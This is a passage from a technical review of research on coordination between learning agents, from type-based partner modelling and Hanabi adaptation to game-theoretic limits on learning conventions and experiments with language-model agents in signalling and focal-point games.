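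Whether a wrong list does harm also depends on the task. In one example from Albrecht and colleagues, a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent only has to match it once. If the agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", neither type is correct, but the agent succeeds by the second move because both types predict that the partner will go right. An agent whose only type is "right, left, repeated" picks the wrong side every time, but it keeps expecting the next move to succeed, so it never tries anything else. Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a general learning model to the list, so that the agent can learn the partner's actual pattern if none of the prepared types fits.

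Hanabi researchers have met the same difficulty. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) discuss an earlier method that keeps a pool of trained agents, identifies which one the new partner most resembles, and plays accordingly. They point out that it does well only if the pool contains a policy similar to the partner's.

### Few-shot coordination in Hanabi

Nekoei and colleagues asked what happens when the agent has no such list and must learn about its partner by further training. They took Hanabi agents trained by several methods and paired each with five partners whose policies stayed fixed. All the learners then used the same form of reinforcement learning to improve with each partner. The main measure was adaptation regret, the total number of points lost along the way:

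R = T × C − (sum of the scores in T games),

where C is the best possible score, here 25. An agent that scored 5 in each of its first ten games and 20 in the next ninety would have a regret of 10 × 20 + 90 × 5 = 650. The measure therefore counts both a bad start and slow improvement.

Nekoei and colleagues report in their results section that agents needed millions of episodes (complete games) to adapt to a partner built with a different method or network design. In their abstract, the figure is millions of "interaction samples", which could be smaller units than whole games. In their conclusion, they claim only that no method adapted well in less than thousands of episodes, even after careful tuning. By any of these counts, this kind of training is too slow for agents that will meet only ten or a hundred times.

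Being good at coordinating with new partners did not make agents quick to adapt to them either. Off-belief learning was among the best methods for zero-shot coordination, but agents trained by simple independent learning, in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment, mostly adapted just as fast. With the most varied set of partners, both started from the same score. The independent learner was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, and the off-belief agent overtook it only after 200,000. All the agents updated in the same way, so the comparison is between the policies they started with and does not show how fast a method designed for adaptation could be.

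In the worked example, Alice needs only four observations because she already knows both codes and how to respond to each, and only has to choose between them. The Hanabi agents needed thousands of games because they had to learn both what their partner's hints meant and how to play with those meanings, by making many small changes to a neural network. Hanabi itself adds some of the difficulty, since a hint's effect on the score may show up only many moves later.

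### Results from 2026

A more recent approach, in-context reinforcement learning, tries to avoid retraining. A sequence model, the kind of network used in language models, takes the record of the interaction so far and produces the next action. Its weights do not change, so it can adapt only by using the record. If this worked, the model would do something like Bayesian identification without an explicit list of partner types.

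In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in-context reinforcement learning in OvercookedV2. They trained one model on records of other agents improving from random play to competence, hoping that it would continue the pattern with a new partner. They trained another to predict an expert's action from the history. The training data contained about 150 million steps with 80 teammates, all trained by reinforcement learning. They then tested both models with hand-written partners that behaved quite differently from those teammates.

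Scores barely rose over 100 episodes with the same fixed partner. In familiar kitchens, the two models averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and an agent that acted at random also averaged 7.4. In unfamiliar kitchens, the models averaged 2.6 and 6.9, while the random agent averaged 8.0. Longer histories, larger models and information about the partner's actions did not help consistently.

The averages are a crude measure because the agent often had little influence on the score. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most self-sufficient partners scored between 35 and 40 points whatever the agent did, and both models scored exactly zero with the two least capable groups of partners. The other two kitchens are more informative, but they gave opposite results. In one, the models averaged −7.9 and −15.9 while the random agent scored 0, so the models were hindering their partners. In the other, they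 averaged 5.5 and 9.1, compared with 0.2 for the random agent. The flat curves are better evidence than the averages that the models were not learning about their partners, although the curves also mean little where the partner's own ability determined the score.

*JaxAHT* (2026), another comparison, from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, found some benefit from partner modelling. It compared a standard reinforcement learning agent with two that also learn to summarize their teammate's behaviour from the interaction history. The researchers gave all three the same amount of training in each game and tuned each method separately. They then tested the agents with unfamiliar teammates and divided each score by the best known score with that teammate, so that a weak teammate would not count against the agent.

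The results depended on the game. One modelling agent did much better than the standard agent in two Overcooked kitchens, and the other did better in one of them. All three agents performed about equally in a game of collecting food on a grid. In a small version of Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks, both modelling agents scored markedly lower than the standard one. The researchers suggest that modelling helps in Overcooked because the best response changes sharply with the partner's role, such as carrying onions or delivering dishes. Elsewhere, the extra training objective may compete with the goal of scoring points. They also cite a 2025 finding by Mon-Williams and colleagues that agents with memory start to model their partners without a special objective when the task requires it.

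No method of producing training partners came first in every game, either. The three strongest overall were ROTATE, published in 2025, and the older FCP and CoMeDi. The study left out full Hanabi because it required too much computation, so the results don't show whether newer agents would adapt faster than those of Nekoei and colleagues.

*JaxAHT* estimates the best possible score with each test teammate by training agents with that teammate alone. Agents trained with a varied group sometimes scored higher, despite never having met the teammate. Even long practice with a fixed partner may therefore fail to find the best response if the partner is hard to learn from, and experience with other partners can partly make up for this.

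### The cost of probing

An agent can also learn faster by choosing actions that test its partner. If Bob always follows his code, Alice learns it the first time she uses the light. Over n rounds, removing the wall every time earns 5n points. Using the light in the first round earns 0 on average, since Bob is equally likely to gain or lose 10, but after that she can signal correctly and earn 10 a round. Her average total is then 10(n − 1), which is larger than 5n when n is at least 3.

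Albrecht and colleagues note that an agent that plans far enough ahead makes this trade-off automatically, because its expected payoffs include the value of what each action would reveal. An agent that looks only one round ahead will always remove the wall. The reasoning also assumes that Bob's true type is on the list. If Bob guessed at random, Alice would give up some payoff to run the test and learn nothing useful.

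Probing becomes much less attractive when a failed test does serious damage. Let a wrong guess cost L points instead of 10. The same calculation then shows that testing is worthwhile only if

n > 1 + L/10.

With L = 1,000, Alice needs at least 102 rounds to recover the expected loss from the test. If the situation comes up in only 1% of interactions, she needs more than 10,000 interactions. The test also risks the outcome she wants to avoid. A car could learn whether another car gives way by pulling out in front of it, but if the other car doesn't give way, the two will already have collided.

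If a failed test ends the partnership, Alice should never test the light with these payoffs. Half the time the test succeeds and the pair earns 10n in total. Otherwise the pair loses L and plays no further rounds. The average is 5n − L/2, which is below 5n for every n. A failed test was useful before only because Alice could reverse her code in the next round.

Some partners keep playing after a bad test but never go back to their old behaviour. Albrecht and colleagues describe one that chooses C as long as the agent chose C in the previous round. If the agent chooses D, the partner may switch to D for good, with probability 0.1 or 0.5 depending on its type. They use the example to show that an agent can come to predict its partner correctly without knowing its type, but it also shows how little an agent may learn from a dangerous test. If the two types are equally likely, a single D has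 a 30% chance of making the partner switch permanently. If the partner stays with C, the agent's confidence that it has the more patient type rises only from 50% to 64%.

Agents may also give up some payoff to provide information that only their partner will use. Stone and colleagues discuss a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling one of three levers with random payoffs. Only the teacher knows each lever's average payoff, and the learner cannot pull the best lever. The learner first tries any of its two levers that neither player has pulled, then always pulls the one with the better payoffs so far. The teacher can pull the best lever, or it can give up some payoff by pulling another to show the learner what that lever is worth. The learner's rule never changes, but its choices depend on what the teacher has shown it. Because the teacher knows this rule, it can work out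 when a demonstration is worth the lost payoff. Stone and colleagues left open what the teacher should do if it does not know the rule.

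## What goes wrong when both agents are learning

Two agents that are learning about each other have a harder task than an agent whose partner follows a fixed rule. What Alice learned about Bob in the last round may no longer hold, because Bob has been learning about Alice too. In the best case, though, two strangers who are both learning can build a convention within a round or two.

### Building a convention from shared history

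Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out the best way to play certain repeated coordination games in which both players have the same preferences. The players may have no common names for their options, so they cannot agree in advance on "the left one". But if they see each other's choices, they can soon tell the options apart by how they were played before, and can both use a description such as "the one we both chose".

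Suppose there are two such options, and a match is worth 1 point. Alice and Bob each pick at random and match with probability 1/2. If they match, both repeat their choice. If they don't, exactly one of them has to switch, but nothing indicates which one, so both pick at random again. On average, they miss 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 round.

With three options, the players are less likely to match in the first round than with two, but a mismatch is more useful because it leaves exactly one option that neither Alice nor Bob chose. Both pick that option in the second round and stay with it. They miss the first round with probability 2/3 and never miss again, so the average number of missed rounds is 2/3. Three options are therefore harder than two if the players meet once, and easier if they meet at least twice.

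History helps even more with the ten identical levers from the lever game, if the players can recognize each lever from one round to the next. After a mismatch, they can ignore the eight levers neither has touched and choose at random between the two they pulled. Each further round then succeeds with probability 1/2, and the average number of misses is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

| Identical options | Average misses in one round | Average misses in ten rounds | Average points in ten rounds |
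|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 8.2 |

A pair that would lose 90% of the available points in a single round with ten levers loses only 18% over ten rounds.

These figures depend on the game continuing after a miss. If the first miss ended it, the ten-round averages would fall to 5 points with two options, 3.3 with three and 1 with ten. The figures also depend on the players seeing each other's choices. If Alice learns only that the round failed, she cannot tell which of the three options Bob did not choose.

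Crawford and Haller also analyse games in which players sometimes choose an action that pays less than another whatever the partner does, hoping to create a useful precedent. Alice made a similar sacrifice when she tested Bob's reading of the light, but she did it to find an existing convention rather than to help create one.

### The rule that both players need

The players in these examples also follow the same rule for using their history. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that players cannot learn this rule from the history itself. After a match in the two-option game, the pair can earn full points by repeating their choices or by alternating between the two options. If Alice repeats and Bob alternates, they fail to match in the next round. Nor can they work out the rule from a longer run of matches, because five matches on the left fit both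 "always left" and "left five times, then right".

With three options, the objection largely disappears. After a match, the two remaining options look alike, so repeating is the only safe choice. After a mismatch, only the unused option stands out. Goyal and Janssen accept that two players who each look for the best joint plan will then find the same one. With four options, there are again several best plans. After a mismatch, the players can choose between the two options they have used or between the two they have not. Either plan gives them an even chance of matching if both follow it, but if Alice keeps to the used options and Bob keeps to the unused ones, they will never match.

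The objection is logically sound but probably matters little for a rule as natural as repeating what worked, because most designers would choose that rule without consulting each other. Goyal and Janssen would call this a convention too, and they conclude that some conventions have to exist before agents can learn others.

### When both agents switch

If an agent copies its partner's previous choice and the partner never moves, the two match from the second round onwards. But if Alice and Bob both follow this rule, and Alice starts on the left and Bob on the right, they swap sides every round and never meet, even though each has adapted correctly to what the other just did.

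Two learning agents can also fail to coordinate because neither changes its choice. Goyal and Janssen describe two players who choose different options forever, because each expects the other to realise that it should switch. A standard model of sophisticated learning allows this behaviour, since however many times the players fail to coordinate, neither can be certain that the other will not switch next time.

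After two agents fail to coordinate, they succeed in the next round only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability 0.5, this takes two more rounds on average, as in the narrow tunnel example. If each switches with probability 0.99, it takes about 50. Two quick learners can therefore do much worse than a quick learner paired with a slow one. If Alice switches with probability 0.9 and Bob with probability 0.1, their chance of success is 0.82 in each round.

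A partner with a long memory causes a different problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) discusses fictitious play, a classic learning rule in which Bob chooses the best reply to the overall frequencies of Alice's past actions. If Alice has chosen left 100 times, she must choose right more than 100 times before Bob follows, and the longer their history, the more rounds this takes. If she tries right for 50 rounds, earns nothing and gives up, she will conclude that right does not work with Bob, although it would have earned the full reward if she had kept going.

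### Beliefs about a partner who also has beliefs

Alice might avoid these failures by learning how Bob learns. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved an encouraging theorem about players who do this. The players use Bayes' rule, as Alice did with a fixed partner, but they have beliefs about the partner's entire strategy for the repeated game, including how the partner will react to what it sees.

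Goyal and Janssen explain that the theorem requires each player's prior to give positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening in the game. A prior meets this condition if it gives some weight to the partner's true strategy, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth. When the condition holds, the players eventually predict each other correctly, and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

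Goyal and Janssen illustrate the condition with a partner who always makes the same choice. Extending their example to two learners shows why the condition is hard to meet. Alice believes that Bob will eventually settle on left, with a 2/3 chance of doing so in each round until he does, so she chooses left. Bob believes that Alice will settle on right, with the same odds, so he chooses right. They fail to coordinate in every round, but each still thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will switch in the next one, so neither changes.

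Now suppose that each agent also assigns a 1% prior probability to the other never switching. If Bob really did choose right forever, then after four misses Alice would assign a 45% probability to his never switching and a 63% probability to his choosing right again, so she would choose right in round five.

But Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice. In round five, she moves to the right just as he moves to the left. Each takes the other's move for the permanent switch it expected, so in round six both move back and miss each other again. Both have now seen something to which their priors gave zero probability, so they cannot use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs. Adding the 1% chance of a partner that does not learn made each agent behave in a way that the other's prior did not allow for.

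Loftin and Oliehoek point out that this problem is circular. Alice's prior has to include Bob's true beliefs about her strategy, but her strategy depends on her prior. The economist John Nachbar found a related obstacle in 1997. In a broad class of repeated games, if each player's prior covers a rich and even-handed range of strategies, and each can learn to predict any strategy in that range, then a player's best reply falls outside the range its partner can predict. His result is not specifically about common-interest games. It rules out a general method for choosing open-minded priors, but players whose priors happen to fit each other can still succeed.

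Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also guarantees less than full coordination. Goyal and Janssen note that the players may approach an equilibrium in which both choose at random forever. With two options, they would then match only half the time.

The theorem assumes that each player knows its own payoffs and has suitable beliefs about its partner's strategy. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young prove that when perfectly rational players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, there are games in which no learning rule lets them predict each other, even approximately. Alice's prediction affects what she does, and Bob sees her actions and may change his behaviour, which makes her prediction wrong. A positive fraction of the time, the probability she predicts for one of Bob's actions is far from the true one.

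Their result rules out learning to predict from observed actions alone in those games. It does not directly apply to a common-interest game in which everyone knows the payoffs are shared, because the players are then certain of each other's payoffs. It is more relevant when agents have different owners and may not know how closely their goals agree.

### A forgiving partner can still be impossible to learn

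Loftin and Oliehoek ask how well Alice can do if she makes no assumptions about Bob's beliefs. One danger is that Bob may not forgive mistakes. In their example, a match gives a reward of 2, and Bob also has a safe fallback that gives 1 whatever Alice does. One possible Bob plays left, but switches to the fallback permanently if Alice ever chooses right. Another plays right, and switches if she ever chooses left. Alice could average 2 with either if she knew which one she faced. If she does not know, the best she can do is toss a coin, which gives her 1.5 on average. Loftin and Oliehoek think it is reasonable to expect some agents to retreat to a safe strategy when a partner does not at first behave as expected.

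Their main theorem gives Alice a partner who always forgives. Whatever has happened so far, if she commits to one option for good, her long-run average payoff depends only on which option it is. Fictitious play has this property in common-interest games. Even so, no learning algorithm can guarantee Alice as much as the best single option would have paid. In a matching game with N options and a payoff of 1 for a match, every algorithm has some forgiving Bob against whom her average falls short by almost

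½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

or more. This is about 0.06 points per round with three options and 0.32 with ten.

In the proof, Bob knows Alice's algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one option, Bob chooses at random until Alice has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches her only on the option she was least likely to settle on. That option would have earned her 1 in almost every round, but she will probably earn about 1/N per round for the rest of the game.

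If the algorithm never stops exploring, Bob uses a different trick. Each time Alice tries an option, he chooses at random for long enough that she has almost certainly moved on before he starts to match her. Every option would have worked if she had stayed with it. (An algorithm may also do either of these things by chance, and the theorem covers that case by combining the two arguments.)

The game has common-interest payoffs, but this Bob does not act like a teammate, since he adapts to keep Alice from learning. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every adaptive partner, so it gives no estimate of how often real agents will fail. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that future work assume a partner who adapts only when he expects this to serve the shared goal. For algorithms that may either settle or keep exploring, the Bob in the proof may follow a strategy that no computer could run,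 so it remains open whether some computable algorithm can succeed with every forgiving partner that a computer could run.

The theorem also concerns an unlimited number of rounds. In a short interaction, Alice can fail to learn even if Bob is not cunning in this way. Many learning programs begin by trying options at random. If Bob does this for his first ten rounds and Alice meets him only ten times, she gets no evidence of how he will eventually behave.

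### How long larger groups may need

Groups that can find an equilibrium may still take a very long time to reach it. *How long to equilibrium?* (Hart and Mansour, 2010) proves that when each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs, the communication needed to reach a Nash equilibrium (the kind discussed so far) can grow exponentially with the number of players. Players may communicate through their actions, so this also limits how quickly they can learn from watching each other.

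An earlier version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007), shows that n players with two actions each may need to exchange at least 2ⁿ bits to reach a Nash equilibrium if nobody randomizes. For 20 players, this is about a million bits. Each player conveys one bit per round by choosing between two actions, so the group may need more than 52,000 rounds. If the players first receive signals that may be correlated, they can aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium, for which the communication needed grows only polynomially with n.

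This bound is a worst case over all games, including those with conflicting interests, so it applies poorly to teammates. In a common-interest game, an agent that knows its own payoffs knows everyone's, so it can find the best joint actions without communicating. If several are equally good, the agents can choose the same one by following a tie-breaking rule that their designers agreed on beforehand. The bound is more relevant to a large group whose goals are private and only partly aligned, and is almost uninformative for a pair of agents.

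### Reasoning to different depths

Language-model agents can also fail to coordinate because both switch or both stay. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents that reason to a fixed depth about what their partners believe, intend and will do, an ability called theory of mind. A depth-0 agent responds to the situation without modelling its partner. A depth-1 agent assumes that its partner has depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes that its partner has depth 1. Two agents are well matched if their depths differ by exactly one, because the deeper agent then correctly assumes the other's depth.

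In the simplest test, two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds and score 5 points whenever their choices differ. Each game starts from a failure, such as both agents having just chosen A. An agent of depth 0 then moves to B. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to do that, so it stays on A. An agent of depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it moves to B. Two agents therefore fail again if both have depth 1, because both stay, or if each has depth 0 or 2, because both move.

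Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct. They also tested the agents on two grids, where the agents had to reach their targets without blocking each other, and in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The table gives the range of averages across pairings. For results measured in steps, lower is better, and a failed run counts as the maximum.

| Task | Measure | Mismatched depths | Matched depths |
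|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, remembering the last round | points, maximum 75 | 0 | 75 |
| A or B, with counts of past choices | points, maximum 75 | 0 to 22 | 75 |
| First grid | steps, maximum 30 | 23 to 30 | about 6 |
| Second, narrower grid | steps, maximum 30 | 30 | 7 to 8 |
| Overcooked | steps, maximum 100 | 84 to 100 | 44 to 51 |

The effect is very large, but the tasks are well suited to producing it. With only two options, depths 0 and 2 lead to the same move, so depth matters mainly because it determines which agent gives way. A fixed rule such as "the first player moves" would work just as well.

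Mu and colleagues found a weaker effect when they added a third option and made the model's outputs more random. When the agents remembered only the last round, mismatched pairs averaged between 41 and 66 points. One matched pairing, with depths 1 and 2, averaged only 47. Because the researchers made both changes together, the test does not show how much each contributed.

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent tries to estimate its partner's depth during play by simulating a partner of each of the three depths and recording how often each one wrongly predicts the real partner's moves. The Follow-the-Leader version acts on the prediction of the simulated partner with the fewest errors. The Hedge version picks a simulated partner at random, and each error makes that one less likely to be picked again. They describe the task as zero-shot coordination, but an agent that learns from its partner's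 moves is doing few-shot coordination.

With partners of fixed depth, the adaptive agent did almost as well as a matched one. In the game with A and B, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 points with partners of depth 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of depth 1, a loss of one round. Hedge averaged between 70 and 73.

The gain was smaller in a wider Overcooked test with several kinds of partner, including agents that did not use language models. The two adaptive versions finished in 48 and 49 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed depth. An older baseline trained by reinforcement learning also took 49 steps, so the adaptive agents were not clearly faster than it, although their results varied less.

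Follow-the-Leader scored 0 points when paired with a copy of itself in the game with A and B. Like two identical agents at the tunnel, the copies make the same choice, learn the same thing from the failure, and clash again in the next round. Two copies of Hedge did better because their random picks sometimes differ. They averaged 68 points when they remembered only the last round and 64 when they used counts of past choices.

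## How language-model agents behave at a first meeting

Two language models that have never interacted still have a lot in common, because much of the human writing they learned from is probably the same, even if different companies trained them. If both associate a switched-on light with dogs more than with cats, they might interpret the light the same way. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, usually starts training with no information about what its actions are called, so "light on" and "light off" are interchangeable to it.

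### Focal points

Schelling's focal points depend on shared associations like these. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes him as writing that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". For example, suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random guesses would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100, and two people picking at random among those three would match a third of the time. Matching on one of these numbers wins the same prize as matching on any other, but each player expects the other to think of them too.

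Schelling's own evidence came from informal experiments. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied pure coordination games experimentally in *The Nature of Salience* and a companion paper, *Focal points in pure coordination games*. In these games every successful match has the same payoff, so players can only use the options' labels to choose between them. Other researchers have since widely replicated the finding that labels that stand out help players coordinate, and *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes such labels as very effective in these games.

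Hu and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which agents share no meaningful labels. This assumption suits agents that learn from scratch, but a language model is given a written description of the game, which supplies such labels.

### The same questions for people and models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions. The human answers came from experiments that Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, with around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham and 14 questions for each city. Depending on the instructions, people simply picked an answer, guessed what another participant would choose, or tried to coordinate with that participant. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

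The measure was the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

CI = sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options j, divided by n(n − 1),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ the number who chose option j. If ten players face four options and split 6, 2, 1 and 1, the index is (30 + 2)/90, or about 0.36. Random choice would give 0.25 on average. To compare questions of different lengths, the researchers multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 and this group scores 1.42.

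When the instruction was only to pick an option, models agreed with each other more than people did. Their lead narrowed when people were trying to match, with models remaining competitive on the Amsterdam questions but clearly losing to people on the Nottingham ones. Aharon and colleagues attribute the difference to the cues each group used. People often converged on a culturally familiar answer, while models relied more on the order of the options or on which one was in the middle.

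Longer reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option in the list, although the order was random. That rule works only if the partner sees the same order. When the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, a mixed group of models matched or surpassed human performance on both sets of questions. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. The main results come from open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so they are weaker evidence about newer systems.

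Multiple-choice questions are also fairly easy for language models to coordinate on, because both players see the same question and only have to give the same answer. In a signaling task, by contrast, one player sends a signal and the other reads it, so they have to use the same code from different roles.

### Text agents and code agents

Hayler and colleagues tested this harder kind of coordination with two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and its observations so far, and returns one action at a time. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program for both roles before play begins. The researchers' prompts told both kinds of agent that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for high scores with them.

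For code agents, self-play means running both halves of one program together. The researchers also paired programs the same model wrote on separate occasions, and programs written by different models. The five models were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives their average scores in four of the games.

| Game | Safe fallback | Self-play | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
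|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten-round convention game | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow Tunnel | none | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

In Cat and Dog, the models averaged less than the 1 point Alice could have got by bailing out at once. About half of the games ended in failure, as expected if each program had chosen its code by tossing a coin.

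The choices were not random, however. Two programs by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.54 together, and two by Gemini 3 Pro always scored 10, but with other models' programs they averaged −3.03 and −1.63. Each of these two models had a fairly stable code of its own. Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and its separately written programs averaged −7.50 with each other. (Each same-model average rests on only three pairs of programs, so one clash more or less would change it a great deal.)

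The programs mostly built their codes by putting the words in order and matching them up. Many listed cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, which put "off" first and made a lit bulb mean a dog. Hayler and colleagues point out that alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent that read the rules in German could reverse the code.

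In Narrow Tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. Depending on which program takes which end, the two agents either both wait or both try to enter the middle tile, and they repeat this every turn.

### Opposite conventions that both look natural

Text agents did poorly in Cat and Dog too. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and saw a cat. It wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but then claimed that an action such as turning on a light usually stands for the first option, a cat. It turned on the light to avoid the penalty for removing the wall. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention because a light is an active warning. It guessed dog, and the pair lost 10 points. Bob could have bailed out for 0.5 points, but GPT-5.2's reasoning did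 not include this option.

In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had already identified the problem that a convention can be arbitrary. It went wrong in the next step, when it replaced its doubt about its partner with a reason that seemed convincing from its own perspective. Hayler and colleagues caution that their tests cannot separate two possible causes, weak theory of mind and a failure to recognise that no shared convention exists.

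Some text agents did not even have a usable code. The researchers prompted each one 100 times in the same situation to see how often it chose each action. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on, whichever animal they saw, so even a partner who knew these models perfectly would learn nothing about the animal from the light. A likely reason is that a text agent sees only one animal at a time. A code agent has to write down what Alice does in both cases, but nothing makes a text agent's answer for a cat fit the answer it would have given for a dog.

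Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, behaved best. They removed the wall when playing Alice and bailed out when they saw an unexplained light while playing Bob.

Changing the wording affected these habits, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Responding to the new labels could have been sensible if they supplied a focal point, but the models shifted in opposite directions, so the labels gave them no common reason to act differently.

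Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable code could then use the light safely and earn 10. GPT-5.2 became more confident in signalling, removing the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. But its signalling was no more consistent, and it turned the light on for both animals.

### More reasoning and newer models

Hayler and colleagues then varied how much the models reasoned before acting. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort. When it reasoned longer, it more often invented a convention and assumed its partner would share it. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its averages of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 have standard errors of about 1, so they show no clear trend.

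Three stronger models went the other way. The table shows how often each, as Alice, removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |

In almost every other case they used the light. With a Bob who always guesses and is equally likely to have either code, signalling with it earns 0 on average, so Alice's expected score is 5 times her rate of removing the wall. At high effort, her expected score is about 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5 for Grok 4.5 and 3.7 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol would do better to bail out every time. It also removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so a newer model in the same family is not necessarily a safer partner. More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5, but no general rule about capability or effort fits all of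 these results.

### Where language helps

The agents' preference for ordering, which caused problems in Cat and Dog, worked very well in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. In this game, two players each hold card 1 or card 2. The first chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before responding. If both choose B, they get 8 whatever the cards are. They can get 10 if the first player uses A and C to show which card it has, but either letter could stand for either card. If they get nothing when the second player misreads the signal, signalling earns more on average than both choosing B only if the second player reads it correctly more than 80% of the time.

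Code agents from different models averaged 9.53 and failed in only 3% of games, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. Agents that couldn't use the labels' meaning would have to settle for a fallback worth 8. Letters and numbers each have one familiar order, whereas "on" and "off" in Cat and Dog have at least two, and the models disagreed about which to use. Text agents were less reliable in this game. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.80 and 7.88 with their own copies and failed about a fifth of the time, so the fallback would have been slightly better for them.

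Text agents did better in Hint-Guess, a game in which each card has a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a clue. If the hinter has a card identical or similar to the target, that card is the obvious clue. If not, the guesser can sometimes work out the target by elimination. Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2C, and the hinter holds 1B and 3A. If the hinter shows 3A, the target is probably 2C, because the hinter would have shown its own 1B if the target were 1B.

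Human players succeed in 75% of Hint-Guess games, and text agents from different companies did about as well. A separate test covered four selected kinds of situation, with 12 games per hinter in each. The text agents won every game in three kinds and 92% in the fourth, which combined similarity with elimination. Their occasional failures were odd. In one game, the hinter showed 1B to indicate 1B, but GPT-5.4 guessed 1A because it had constructed an efficient code in which 1B meant another card. Code agents often relied on such codes and did poorly. They sorted both hands and matched cards by position, which works only if the partner sorts and counts the same way.

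Language models can also find good plans that trial and error tends to miss. In another game, Alice can see whether Bob's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline. Jumping is worthwhile only if Bob pulls the lever and it releases a trampoline, so if Alice jumps, Bob can infer that pulling the lever is safe. Agents trained with two widely used reinforcement learning methods mostly learned never to jump or pull the lever. Code agents from several language models found the better plan by reasoning about both players' moves together.

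### When two focal points compete

A label can do harm if it draws some agents away from an option that already stands out for another reason. In the original version of Tiny Hanabi, only one code always earns 10, and it is in reverse alphabetical order, with C for card 1 and A for card 2. GPT-5.2 worked out this code from the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that used A for card 1 and B for card 2, and described that code as natural. The program averages 9 when paired with itself. The average across models was 6.48, while always choosing B would have given 8.

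Hayler and colleagues built a game to isolate the conflict between choosing the highest payoff and choosing the option that stands out. Agents could choose a lever that paid 1.01 or one that paid less but had a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either rule would have worked if all the models had followed it.

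The ten-round convention game is Cat and Dog repeated, with a blue and a red lever in place of the animals, and a square and a circle in place of the light. Three common programs show how many sensible rules there can be:

- Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the prompt, so a square meant blue.
- Gemini 3 Pro followed the alphabet, so a circle meant blue.
- DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the first lever, then used a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed".

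Each rule works well when both agents use it. But the first two give the shapes opposite meanings, so a pair using one each would lose 10 points in all ten rounds, for a total of −100. If Bob alone reversed his reading after the first mistake, the pair would score 80. The agents had enough history to make this correction, but the programs they wrote did not use past results.

Text agents, which decide round by round, did much better. Playing with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71. Hayler and colleagues did not test text agents built on different models together in this game.

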